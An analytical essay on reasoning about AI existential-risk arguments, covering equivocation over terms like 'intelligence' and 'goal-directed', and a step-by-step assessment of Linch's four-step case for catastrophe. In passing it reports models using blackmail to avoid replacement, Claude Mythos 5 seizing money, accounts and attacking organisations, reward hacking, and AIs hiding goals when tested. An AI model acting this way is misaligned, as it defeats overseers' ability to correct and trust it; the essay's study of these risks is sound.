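Two people can give figures for AI risk that look comparable but concern different events. Similarly, a reader of a single argument may accept one premise because she takes a word in one sense, and the next because she takes it in another. This equivocation leaves the premises unconnected.

Equivocation is harder to spot with a word like "powerful" than with "bank", whose senses (a riverside and a lender) are far apart. An AI might be powerful because it does a great deal of valuable work, or because it could defeat every army on Earth. Someone thinking about valuable work may agree that AI will become extremely powerful, then think about armies and agree that an extremely powerful AI could destroy humanity. Agreeing to both claims doesn't give her a reason to expect destruction, because she understood "powerful" differently in each.

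Equivocation often begins with concept stretching, which means widening a term to cover cases it did not first describe. The political scientist Sartori (1970) criticized his colleagues for this in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*. There had been about 80 states in 1946, he expected there would soon be 150, and researchers wanted to compare them all using terms from Western politics. The easiest way to do this was to loosen the terms until they fitted everywhere. Sartori objected that researchers could then cover more countries "only by saying less" about them. The word "agent" can be stretched in a similar way. If it covers thermostats, chess programs and systems that plan for months, companies will certainly build agents, but it is hard to conclude anything from that.

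Short arguments tend to rely more on a few broad words, such as "intelligence", "goal", "agent", "aligned" and "power". An author with only two premises has to make each one cover a lot, and a broad word is the easiest way to do it. Carlsmith specifies three properties that an APS system must have, while Cappelen and colleagues use only the phrase "extremely powerful" in their two-premise argument. Long arguments carry a different risk, because a word that appears in six premises has more chances to change its meaning. A reader therefore has to check the key terms in both short and long arguments.

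### Replacing the word with its definition

A reader can check a word by writing out a definition and putting it in place of the word in every premise and in the conclusion. The reader then estimates the probability of each premise again. If two definitions both seem reasonable, the reader does this once with each.

Consider an argument with two premises:

1. People will build superintelligent AI this century.
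2. If they do, they will lose control of it.

"Superintelligent" could mean better than any individual expert at most intellectual work or, in a stronger sense, able to outwit all of humanity working together. A reader might think the weaker kind is likely but fairly easy to control, and the stronger kind is unlikely but very hard to control.

| How the reader takes "superintelligent" | Premise 1 | Premise 2, given premise 1 | Both |
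|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sense throughout | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Strong sense throughout | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Whichever sense makes the premise easier to accept | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Whichever sense makes the premise harder to accept | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The reader believes there is a 27% chance of losing control, whichever definition she uses. If she switches definitions between the premises, she can get 81%, and a sceptic who switches the other way can get 9%, but neither figure is the probability of anything she has described.

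The two consistent answers need not be equal. Any AI that could outwit all of humanity would also be better than individual experts, so the weak sense covers every case that the strong sense does and can never give a lower total. The totals match here only because the reader's figures imply that people never lose control of an AI that is superintelligent only in the weak sense.

### Müller and Cannon on "intelligence"

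A well-developed charge of equivocation comes from Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct what they call the standard argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. There is a realistic chance that people will build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
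3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Both premises draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines intelligence in two ways. When he discusses superintelligence, he means an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. When he discusses orthogonality, he means skill at finding the means to a given end, which they call instrumental intelligence. They think each premise is true in its own sense, but the conclusion then doesn't follow, because a system with general intelligence can do more than find means to ends, and its other abilities might affect which goals it keeps.

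They try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises refer to general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful. A person whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, so a system that far exceeds people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same.

If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence, the problem is with the singularity claim. Programs already play Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They find it arbitrary to suppose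 that a program able to reconsider its problem as the general does could work out the advantages of killing all humans but could never think that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

They consider two further ways to repair the argument. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so an intelligent system has nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. They reply that defenders of the argument have neither stated nor justified this assumption. The second is to say that an AI might see that its goal is wrong and still lack any motivation to change it. They point out that the argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They allow that they may have made a mistake, and that AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do very significant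 damage.

### Replies to the charge

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and supposes that it considers protecting ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and the only standard it has is the number of paperclips. Since changing goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, it stays as it is. (He allows for odd exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI changes its goal, and offer it a mountain of paperclips if it does.)

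He also thinks the word "accessible" is ambiguous when people say that some thoughts are accessible to an AI and others are not. A system may be able to consider a claim without being able to conclude that it is true. A very intelligent system could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be less likely than a stupid one to believe it. In the same way, the Go program can consider whether anything matters more than winning, but by the standard of its own goal, nothing does.

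This reply assumes that the AI has only its own goal to judge by. Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them would compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. He doubts that they are all true, but he admits that part of his case is slightly circular, because it takes for granted that an AI can have a stable final goal. He can't rule out that they are all true, so he thinks this possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

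His reply is most convincing for a machine with one clear goal. He suggests that people revise their goals largely because they are confused about what they want. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and may be closer to a confused person than to the paperclip machine. If so, reflection could change their goals, for better or worse.

Müller and Cannon are right that the two premises rest on different definitions, but we can fix this by using general intelligence throughout and adding the premise that a system with general intelligence might well have a dangerous goal and keep it after thinking it over. That premise is open to dispute, though Häggström gives some reason to believe it. With it added, the argument no longer equivocates, and the disagreement is about how probable the premise is.

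The word "can" in the orthogonality thesis also needs checking. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, but this is too unlikely to plan for. If "can" means only that every combination of intelligence and goals is possible in principle, the thesis does not show that developers have a realistic chance of building a dangerous combination.

The reconstruction is also simpler than the original. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, an online exercise in mapping the debate, points out that Bostrom's argument relies on instrumental convergence and has a single AI gaining complete dominance. Müller and Cannon put neither claim in their premises. The exercise still treats the two versions as essentially the same, which seems fair here because neither claim settles whether a superintelligent system would revise its goals.

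### Whether the charge applies to Carlsmith

Carlsmith describes intelligence as a loose cluster of abilities and adds that "very little will rest on the term". In a footnote he invites readers who dislike the word to replace it with a list of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He says he does not mean a broader notion like "achieving objectives", which is close to what Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence.

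None of his six premises contains the word "intelligence". They refer to APS systems, which have to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring power. His argument also does not need the orthogonality thesis, because premise 3 is about how hard it will be to build safe systems, not which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Müller and Cannon's charge therefore does not hold against this version. Their point about reflection still matters, since an APS system that reconsidered a harmful goal and dropped it would be less likely to seek power. That is a reason to lower the probabilities of premises 3 and 4, but the conclusion still follows from the premises.

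Other words in the argument are harder to hold to one meaning. Thorstad concentrates on "misaligned", which appears in a shorter wording of the premises. If an AI is misaligned whenever it has a goal that people would find undesirable, then an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. Developers may well build systems like that, but nobody expects them to overthrow humanity. To support the later premises, "misaligned" has to mean something much stronger, such as that the AI cares far too little about people losing power, or that it values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs that loss. Thorstad thinks the familiar examples of misalignment fall well short of this. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

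Carlsmith's full wording avoids much of this problem. Premise 3 concerns systems that would seek power in unintended ways, so the tea enthusiast doesn't count. The later premises explicitly raise the standard to a trillion dollars of damage and to permanent disempowerment. But the reader has to adjust her estimates as the standard rises. Suppose she becomes more confident of premise 3 because Claude Mythos 5 went after money and online accounts during security tests. She is now counting systems that seek small amounts of power, so unless she has also learned something about larger amounts, she should lower her estimate of the chance that the systems she counts would go on to cause a trillion dollars of damage.

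### Different readings of "APS system"

A definition helps only if people use it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares says he will use his own concept of AI systems worth worrying about, which doesn't quite fit Carlsmith's definition. His concept covers AI that can reason at enough length and depth to reach what he calls "the Scary Stuff", such as nanotechnology or unlimited hacking.

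Soares also suspects that he reads "agentic planning" as a much weaker condition than Carlsmith does. For Soares, any AI that can design a machine to do a particular job in the real world is planning in pursuit of an objective, even if it only produces designs for people to build. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this view. But he included planning in his definition because planners may have reasons to seek power, and he asks whether this kind of planning would give a system such reasons. He gives the example of squirrels, which hide nuts for the winter but don't do other things that might help them survive it. If "agentic planning" covers systems as limited as squirrels, premise 1 becomes easier to accept, but the premises about power-seeking become harder to accept.

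Soares and Carlsmith were therefore rating different claims when Soares gave 85% to the premise that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and Carlsmith gave it 65%. The same is true of the premise that deployed unsafe systems will disempower humanity, which Soares put at 95% and Carlsmith at 20%. A system that can reach "the Scary Stuff" is much more likely to succeed at disempowering humanity than one that merely beats the best humans at some set of important tasks. Soares acknowledges that his substitution may have affected his answer to this premise, and that more of their real disagreement may concern the difficulty of alignment. They also disagree about the facts, such as how people would respond to a smaller disaster. To measure how much of the gap comes from the definition, one of them would have to estimate every premise again using the other's concept.

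Soares's concept also requires the AI to be more like an alien mind than an extension of a human's will. Carlsmith would omit this requirement because he wants to leave open whether such systems will be aligned. If an author includes the danger in a definition, the later premises become almost certain, but the author then has to show that someone will build a system that fits the definition.

Even a careful definition can be misunderstood. Soares suspected that Carlsmith would not count an AI as an agentic planner if it reliably defers to humans. Carlsmith replied that he would, since a perfect butler also makes plans and understands the situation.

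### Goal-directed systems

Grace finds a similar gap in an argument she outlines and then criticises. One of its claims is that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, partly because goal-directed systems are useful to businesses. Another is that goal-directed superhuman systems will probably have disastrous goals. She doubts that both claims use "goal-directed" in the same sense.

The claim about disaster is strongest for a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences. Such a system has a reason to control anything that could help it, so even goals that seem compatible can lead to conflict. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, they could agree on red cubes but would still compete for the energy needed to make them.

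Businesses may want something much weaker. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to make houses tidier. She adds that if utility maximisers tend to cause harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to avoid them, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

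A defender could reply that a weakly goal-directed system will make itself more consistent over time, because inconsistent preferences leave it worse off. Grace accepts that there is some pressure toward consistency but doubts that it always works. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it fixes the conflict over oranges by valuing them the same as pears, its preferences are still circular.

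She published this in 2022, and recent systems have partly closed the gap. When Mythos 5 ran into obstacles, it found new ways around them, which a collection of fixed reflexes would not do. But it was still pursuing its assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign of wider goals. There is now good evidence that developers will build systems that pursue a task persistently and resourcefully, but much less evidence that they will build systems whose goal is to control everything.

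### Fuzzy concepts in long arguments

The forecaster Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, takes the danger seriously but distrusts very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, partly because they rely on chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts. An argument can look sound at every step and still go wrong because one of its concepts doesn't quite fit the world. He gives the example of a land value tax. In theory the tax shouldn't distort anyone's decisions, because the supply of land is fixed, but somebody has to measure the land's value, and that can introduce distortions.

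This is a better objection to long arguments than the number of steps alone, because a slightly wrong concept can introduce an error at each step. But how much can go wrong depends on which concepts an argument uses and how far their meanings can shift. Carlsmith's six premises mostly reuse one definition, and a two-premise argument about "extremely powerful" AI could easily be vaguer.

### Merging and splitting with ambiguous words

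Merging premises can hide a change of meaning. The two premises about superintelligent AI could become "people will build superintelligent AI this century and lose control of it". "Superintelligent" now appears only once, so readers can't compare two uses and see that the meaning changed. But the mistake remains if the author multiplies 0.9 by 0.9 and gives this sentence a probability of 81%. Under either definition, the merged premise has a probability of 27%, the same as the two separate premises together.

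Splitting can bring the mistake into the open. If we give the two kinds of AI different names, the argument needs three premises:

1. People will build AI that is better than any individual expert (0.9).
2. If they do, they will also build AI that can outwit all of humanity (0.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.33).
3. If they do that too, they will lose control of it (0.9).

The product is again 0.27. This version is longer but easier to assess, because the reader can see that most of the doubt is about the step from better-than-expert AI to AI that can outwit everyone. The two-premise version had no premise about that step.

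### The cost of precision

Sartori's trade-off also means that a more precise definition covers fewer cases. Suppose the reader had given premise 2 a probability of 0.35 in the weak sense instead of 0.3. The total would then be 31.5% in the weak sense and still 27% in the strong sense. The difference of 4.5 percentage points is the probability that people lose control of an AI that is better than individual experts but couldn't outwit all of humanity. A reader who adopts the strong definition and forgets these cases will underestimate the risk.

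Carlsmith's definition has the same limitation. A collection of narrow tools might do terrible damage without any of them having strategic awareness, and his argument would not cover this. The best solution is to keep the definition narrow and estimate the risk from excluded cases separately, as Carlsmith does when he adds a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises. Stretching "APS system" to cover the tools would make premise 1 easier to accept, but the reasons for expecting APS systems to seek power would not apply to the tools.

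A definition is precise enough when the remaining borderline cases would hardly change the estimates. For instance, it is unclear which tasks bring "significant power in today's world", but a reader who would give premise 1 about 95% on any sensible list of tasks doesn't need to settle the question. Sartori wanted his colleagues to think harder about their concepts, but he had little sympathy for a person who refuses to discuss heat without a thermometer. Carlsmith says he would like some of his own concepts to be more precise, and warns readers that they might mislead.

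## A full assessment of one four-step argument

Linchuan Zhang, who writes as Linch, published his four-step case for AI catastrophe in February 2026. Slightly reworded, the steps are:

1. The largest technology companies are building AI that will become better than people at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks.
2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world, instead of only recognising patterns.
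3. Nobody can specify what the systems will want or verify what they will do. Developers can only shape them through training and hope that it works.
4. "This can all end very badly."

Linch wanted to write the simplest case he could, because he thought existing introductions had faults that were easy to fix. In a comment under *The simplest case for AI catastrophe*, the copy he posted on the forum LessWrong, he said he and Claude had aimed for 1,000 to 1,200 words, but the essay had grown to about 2,500. He doesn't predict when superhuman AI will arrive, and he thinks the case for worry is the same whether it takes three years or thirty.

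### From two premises to eight

Step 4 could be a premise or the conclusion. Linch writes that the earlier points alone should be enough to worry most people significantly, and he offers the rest as a sketch of how things might go. On this reading, the argument has three premises, and step 4 is the conclusion. But the sketch adds a claim that isn't in the first three steps, that minds which are better than people at getting what they want, and which want different enough things, will reshape the world for their own purposes. If step 4 stands for that claim, the argument has four premises and concludes that people should be worried.

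Merging the first three steps gives a version with two premises:

1. Companies will build AI that surpasses people at almost all important tasks, much of it will pursue goals in the real world, and nobody will be able to specify or verify those goals.
2. If this happens, it can end very badly.

Splitting step 4 takes more work, because its six words leave most of the content unstated. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate an initial failure from its spread, the failure to intervene, the catastrophe itself and the failure to recover. They want a separate argument for each, since "Evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway." A similar division turns step 4 into the last five of these eight claims:

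1. AI becomes better than people at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks.
2. Many of the systems pursue goals in the real world.
3. Nobody can specify or verify those goals.
4. Some of the goals conflict seriously with human survival or control.
5. The systems act on these goals in ways that would kill people or take control from them.
6. They have the ability and resources to do so on a global scale.
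7. People fail to stop or correct them in time.
8. The damage is permanent.

If "can" means a realistic chance, Linch claims in step 4 only that the last five have a realistic chance of coming true together, given the first three. Linch does not predict that they all will. The long version has to keep that qualification, or it would assume more than the original.

Some arguments have even fewer steps. One reader thought the simplest case would be that somebody asks an AI agent to create a deadly bird flu virus and the agent finds a way. Linch agreed that a simpler case existed in a sense, and pointed to Reardon's *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk*, which consists of one conditional. It argues that anyone who thinks nuclear weapons, bioweapons or climate change are existential risks should think the same of advanced AI, because human intelligence produced those dangers and AI will produce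 more intelligence, faster. Reardon admits that a lot depends on whether AI is enough like human intelligence, whether intelligence is really what produced the weapons, and whether AI will help defenders more than attackers. To check his single premise, a reader would first have to write out at least those three questions.

### What the argument can do without

The removal test, which supposes each claim false in turn, shows that Linch's first step assumes more than he needs. AI that surpassed people at hacking, persuasion and military strategy would be dangerous even if it never learned to fold laundry, one of the tasks he lists as still hard for it. Carlsmith's first premise requires only that AI be good at some set of tasks that bring power. If Linch used that wording, his argument would still have four steps, but it would no longer depend on AI becoming good at housework.

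Linch's argument depends much more on steps 2 and 3. If AI systems only answered questions, or if developers could specify and verify their goals, most of the danger he describes would disappear. Other dangers would remain. A reader suggested adding that life may not be nice, or even tolerable, for most people if a few humans control obedient superhuman AI. Linch replied that most readers already distrust technology executives with that much power, that the essay was long enough, and that the image of a chief executive taking over the world might overshadow his other points. These are good reasons to leave the point out of an introduction. But things could still end very badly if somebody solves the problem in step 3, and the essay gives hardly any reason to think so.

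Competition is another possible reason. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AI systems that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, which may create a risk of catastrophe even if a system is aligned. Step 3 is therefore a point where Linch's argument can fail, though a longer argument for the same conclusion might not need that step.

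In step 4, Linch describes several ways AI systems might kill people. They might do so to prevent interference or the creation of rivals, or as a side effect of something else, such as fighting one another or cooling the whole planet so that data centres run more efficiently. Only one of these routes has to work, so a critic who finds the cold planet ridiculous has not refuted the step. But every route requires some systems to have goals that conflict seriously with ours, to act on those goals, and to escape correction, so the step fails if any of these three claims is false.

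The claim about global ability is slightly less critical. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route in which no AI has to defeat anybody. People hand over more and more decisions until they have lost the knowledge and institutions they would need to take those decisions back. If "very badly" covers a disaster that kills a hundred million people, the argument doesn't need the claim that humanity never recovers.

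Several of the eight claims would probably fail together. If learning from human writing reliably gave AI systems decent values, serious conflicts and harmful actions would both become unlikely, and it would matter less that nobody could verify the systems' goals. The claims that people fail to stop the systems and fail to recover are also connected, because stopping them and recovering both require working communications, trusted institutions and people who can run essential services without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards which look separate may share such dependencies: "Their apparent number is therefore less informative than the dependencies supporting them." Linch mentions another connection when he writes that AI systems increasingly know when somebody is testing them. If a system hides its goals during tests, verification fails and people take longer to realise that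 they have something to correct.

### Evidence for the eight claims

The evidence for steps 1 and 2 is strong. Linch cites the plans and spending of the AI companies, the rapid progress of the past decade, and the economic and military value of systems that act on their own. An AI that runs a factory is worth more than one that gives excellent advice about it. He also mentions laboratory tests in which models used blackmail to avoid being replaced. After he wrote, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real organisations. Those attacks are better evidence than the tests that AI systems pursue assigned tasks persistently.

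As part of his evidence for step 1, Linch writes that in 2022, the median AI researcher in surveys did not expect AI to write simple Python functions until 2027. This puzzled a reader, who asked for a source because the programming tool GitHub Copilot could already write such functions in 2021. Linch pointed to a graph in a published survey and said he had left out the reference because it would have taken too long to explain. Perhaps the researchers were badly out of date or thought the question meant something harder. The survey matters little to step 1 now, because the performance of recent systems supports the step directly.

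The evidence for step 3 is mixed. Developers clearly can't specify or verify the goals of today's systems precisely, and Anthropic could not find a single cause for what Mythos 5 did. Nobody knows whether this will still be true of superhuman systems. Linch expects training to become less reliable, because agents will meet more and more situations unlike any they have seen before. Thorstad thinks systems will misapply their goals less often as they become more capable and train in a wider range of environments, much as people do. The behaviour of Mythos 5 in an unfamiliar security exercise supports Linch's view only slightly, because newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the scenario.

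The evidence for serious conflicts between AI goals and human ones is also mixed, with many small examples but no catastrophic ones. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that catastrophic proxies (stand-ins for what people really value) can exist for a wide class of alignment tests. As the paper notes, this does not show that such proxies are likely. Calculating their probability would require knowing which goals training tends to produce.

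There is only weak evidence that AI systems would act on such goals to the point of killing people or taking control, or that they could do so worldwide. Linch thinks the outcome "follows from ordinary strategic logic" once very capable systems have different goals from ours and act on them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines that logic more closely and finds that misalignment and a vast difference in strength do not guarantee catastrophe. It considers an AI that people can punish, one that is too strong to punish but competes with rivals for what people produce, one without rivals, and one with no long-term stake in humanity's future. Whether Linch's logic holds therefore depends partly on what the AI stands to gain from people. But having something to gain from people would not ensure that the AI treated them well. People have a stake in what pigs produce and,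 as a reader of Linch's essay pointed out, keep billions of them in factory farms.

The evidence is mixed on whether people would fail to correct a dangerous system. Anthropic took months to find one of its four incidents, but both Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tightened their tests afterwards. There is no direct evidence about permanence.

### Words that change their meaning

Step 1 is that AI will be better than humans at tasks, and Linch explains that "humans" here means the best humans. In step 4, the systems are "better than humans at getting what they want", and "humans" now seems to mean all of humanity, defending itself. The meaning of "superintelligent" can shift in the same way.

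The meaning of "goal-seeking" changes between steps 2 and 4, in the way Grace described for "goal-directed". Linch's evidence in step 2 is about systems that finish coding projects and plan trips, but the minds in step 4 have their own goals for the whole world.

The meaning of "different" shifts during the argument. At the end of step 3, the systems' goals are "at least somewhat different" from human goals. In the sketch of the catastrophe they are "different enough", and a few paragraphs later the argument needs only systems that want things "slightly different from what we want". Thorstad's AI that cares slightly too much about green tea fits that last description. If "different" means "different enough to make them kill people or take control", step 4 becomes much easier to accept, but step 3 doesn't establish that the goals differ that much.

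The "cannot" in step 3 could also mean either "cannot yet" or "will still be unable to when it matters". Most of the evidence is about the first meaning.

The most important change is from "can" to "will". The heading of step 4 says that things *can* end badly, but the text beneath it says that the new minds *will* reshape the world, and the conclusion describes not getting what you want as "the default outcome". One commenter praised the "can" as moderate. Linch replied that the essay was more direct than some introductions and more moderate than others.

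Even a careful "can" may mislead, because a writer may use it for something possible but unlikely while readers take it to mean something probable. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) told people about laptop batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours and asked them to write natural sentences. People wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5, the extreme of the range, which few batteries reach. In another experiment, people took even statements with "can" to imply a probable outcome.

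### The results in one table

| Claim | Two-premise version | Linch's version | Danger left if the claim is false | Evidence | Term to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at almost all important tasks | Premise 1 | Step 1 | Much, if AI still excels at tasks that bring power | Strong | "Better than humans" |
| Many systems pursue goals | Premise 1 | Step 2 | Little, apart from misuse | Strong for assigned tasks | "Goal-seeking" |
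| Nobody can specify or verify the goals | Premise 1 | Step 3 | Little, apart from misuse and competition | Mixed | "Cannot" |
| Some goals conflict seriously with ours | Premise 2 | Step 4 | Little, apart from misuse and competition | Mixed | "Different" |
| Systems act on them harmfully | Premise 2 | Step 4 | Little, apart from misuse | Weak | "Goal-seeking" |
| They can do so on a global scale | Premise 2 | Step 4 | Some, through gradual dependence | Weak | "Better than humans" |
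| People fail to stop them | Premise 2 | Step 4 | Little | Mixed | "Stop" (one system or all of them) |
| The damage is permanent | Premise 2 | Step 4 | Much, if "very badly" includes recoverable disasters | Weak | "Very badly" |

The last three columns describe the claims themselves, so they are the same whichever version is used. Only the two columns that give a claim's place in the list depend on the wording.

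Totals calculated from the table are less stable. If a reader rates each premise by its weakest part, the share of premises with at least mixed evidence is one out of two in the short version, three out of four in Linch's, and five out of eight in the long one. None of these fractions is a sensible score for the argument.

### Reporting the result

A reader who has done all this can report the outcome in four entries. For Linch's argument, they might look like this:

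- Weakest claim: AI systems with conflicting goals will act on them to the point of killing people or taking control. The argument can't do without this claim, and the evidence for it is weak.
- What would overturn it: a long record of very capable agents turning down real chances to gain power, in situations where they could not tell that anybody was watching.
- Senses of the key terms: "better than humans" means better than the best individuals; "goal-seeking" means pursuing aims persistently across many situations; "different" means different enough to make human survival or control an obstacle; "very badly" means extinction or permanent loss of control; "can" means that there is a realistic chance.
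- Probability: between 0.5% and 95% in published estimates, given that something like steps 1 to 3 is true.

The range in the last entry comes from estimates for the later premises of Carlsmith's argument, which roughly correspond to step 4. Carlsmith's own figures for his last three premises multiply to 25%. The superforecasters' medians for the same premises multiply to 0.5%, though their overall estimate of 1% implies about 2.4%. Soares gave 95% to a single premise that covers the same events. The match with step 4 is rough because Carlsmith's argument only covers events up to 2070, while Linch's has no deadline, and because Linch's first step describes more capable AI than Carlsmith's does. Carlsmith's third premise is also more demanding than Linch's.

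This range is embarrassingly wide, but it shows where people disagree. It also matters for Linch's two possible conclusions, because showing that catastrophe is the default outcome requires a figure near Soares's, while showing that people should worry requires a much lower one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* holds that even a 5% probability of the worst case should compel decision-makers to treat losing control of AI as a security priority. If steps 1 to 3 are true, Carlsmith's 25% is well above that threshold, and the superforecasters' figure is below it. A probability below 5% may still be reason to worry, since few people would board a plane with a 0.5% chance of crashing.

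The report needs numbers because "can" has no agreed value. Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) compares official scales that translate words into probabilities. "Likely" means 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% to NATO. The panel's scale has no entry for "can" or "could", although its reports use both words repeatedly. Teigen notes that several researchers recommend giving a word and a number together.

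Another 2026 post, on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes something similar to the entry on what would overturn a claim. Its author also presents a four-step case, about losing control of AI, and gives every step a "breaks if" condition. The author asks readers which step fails and on what evidence, and promises to concede in public if one breaks. This is a good habit. Linch's first three steps could all have such conditions, but it is hard to write one for his fourth. If "can" means only that a bad ending is possible, almost no observation could break that step. A condition becomes useful once an author states a probability, because critics can then try to show that the probability is too high.

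### Common errors and how to spot them

- Giving every premise a similar probability. The total falls as the list gets longer. A reader who gives 60% to each premise gets 13% for Linch's own version and 1.7% for the version with eight claims. To keep step 4 at Carlsmith's 25% after splitting it into five equally likely claims, she would have to give each about 76%, assuming the earlier ones.
- Letting well-supported claims vouch for the others. Most of the references support claims that few people dispute. Nearly all of Linch's evidence concerns his first three steps, and step 4 relies mainly on reasoning and analogies.
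- Turning "can" into "will". A summary is more confident than the original. The online bibliography entry for Zhang's *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026) includes an AI-generated abstract, which ends with "a high probability of human displacement or extinction". Linch gives no such probability.
- Treating a failed argument as proof of safety. A critic refutes one route and stops looking. Somebody who shows that developers can control their AI systems still has to ask what those developers will do with them.
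- Using one observation twice. The same fact appears in support of two claims, and the reader raises both probabilities as if there were two facts. If AI systems can recognise tests, this is a reason to expect failures of both verification and correction. But a reader who has already assumed that verification failed for this reason should not raise the probability of failed correction as though she had just learned about the problem.
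- Comparing probabilities of different events. Two percentages appear side by side without their conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance that things turn out "catastrophic" and the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". It also cites a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Only the survey figure comes with that condition, and 38% is a share of researchers, not the probability of a disaster.
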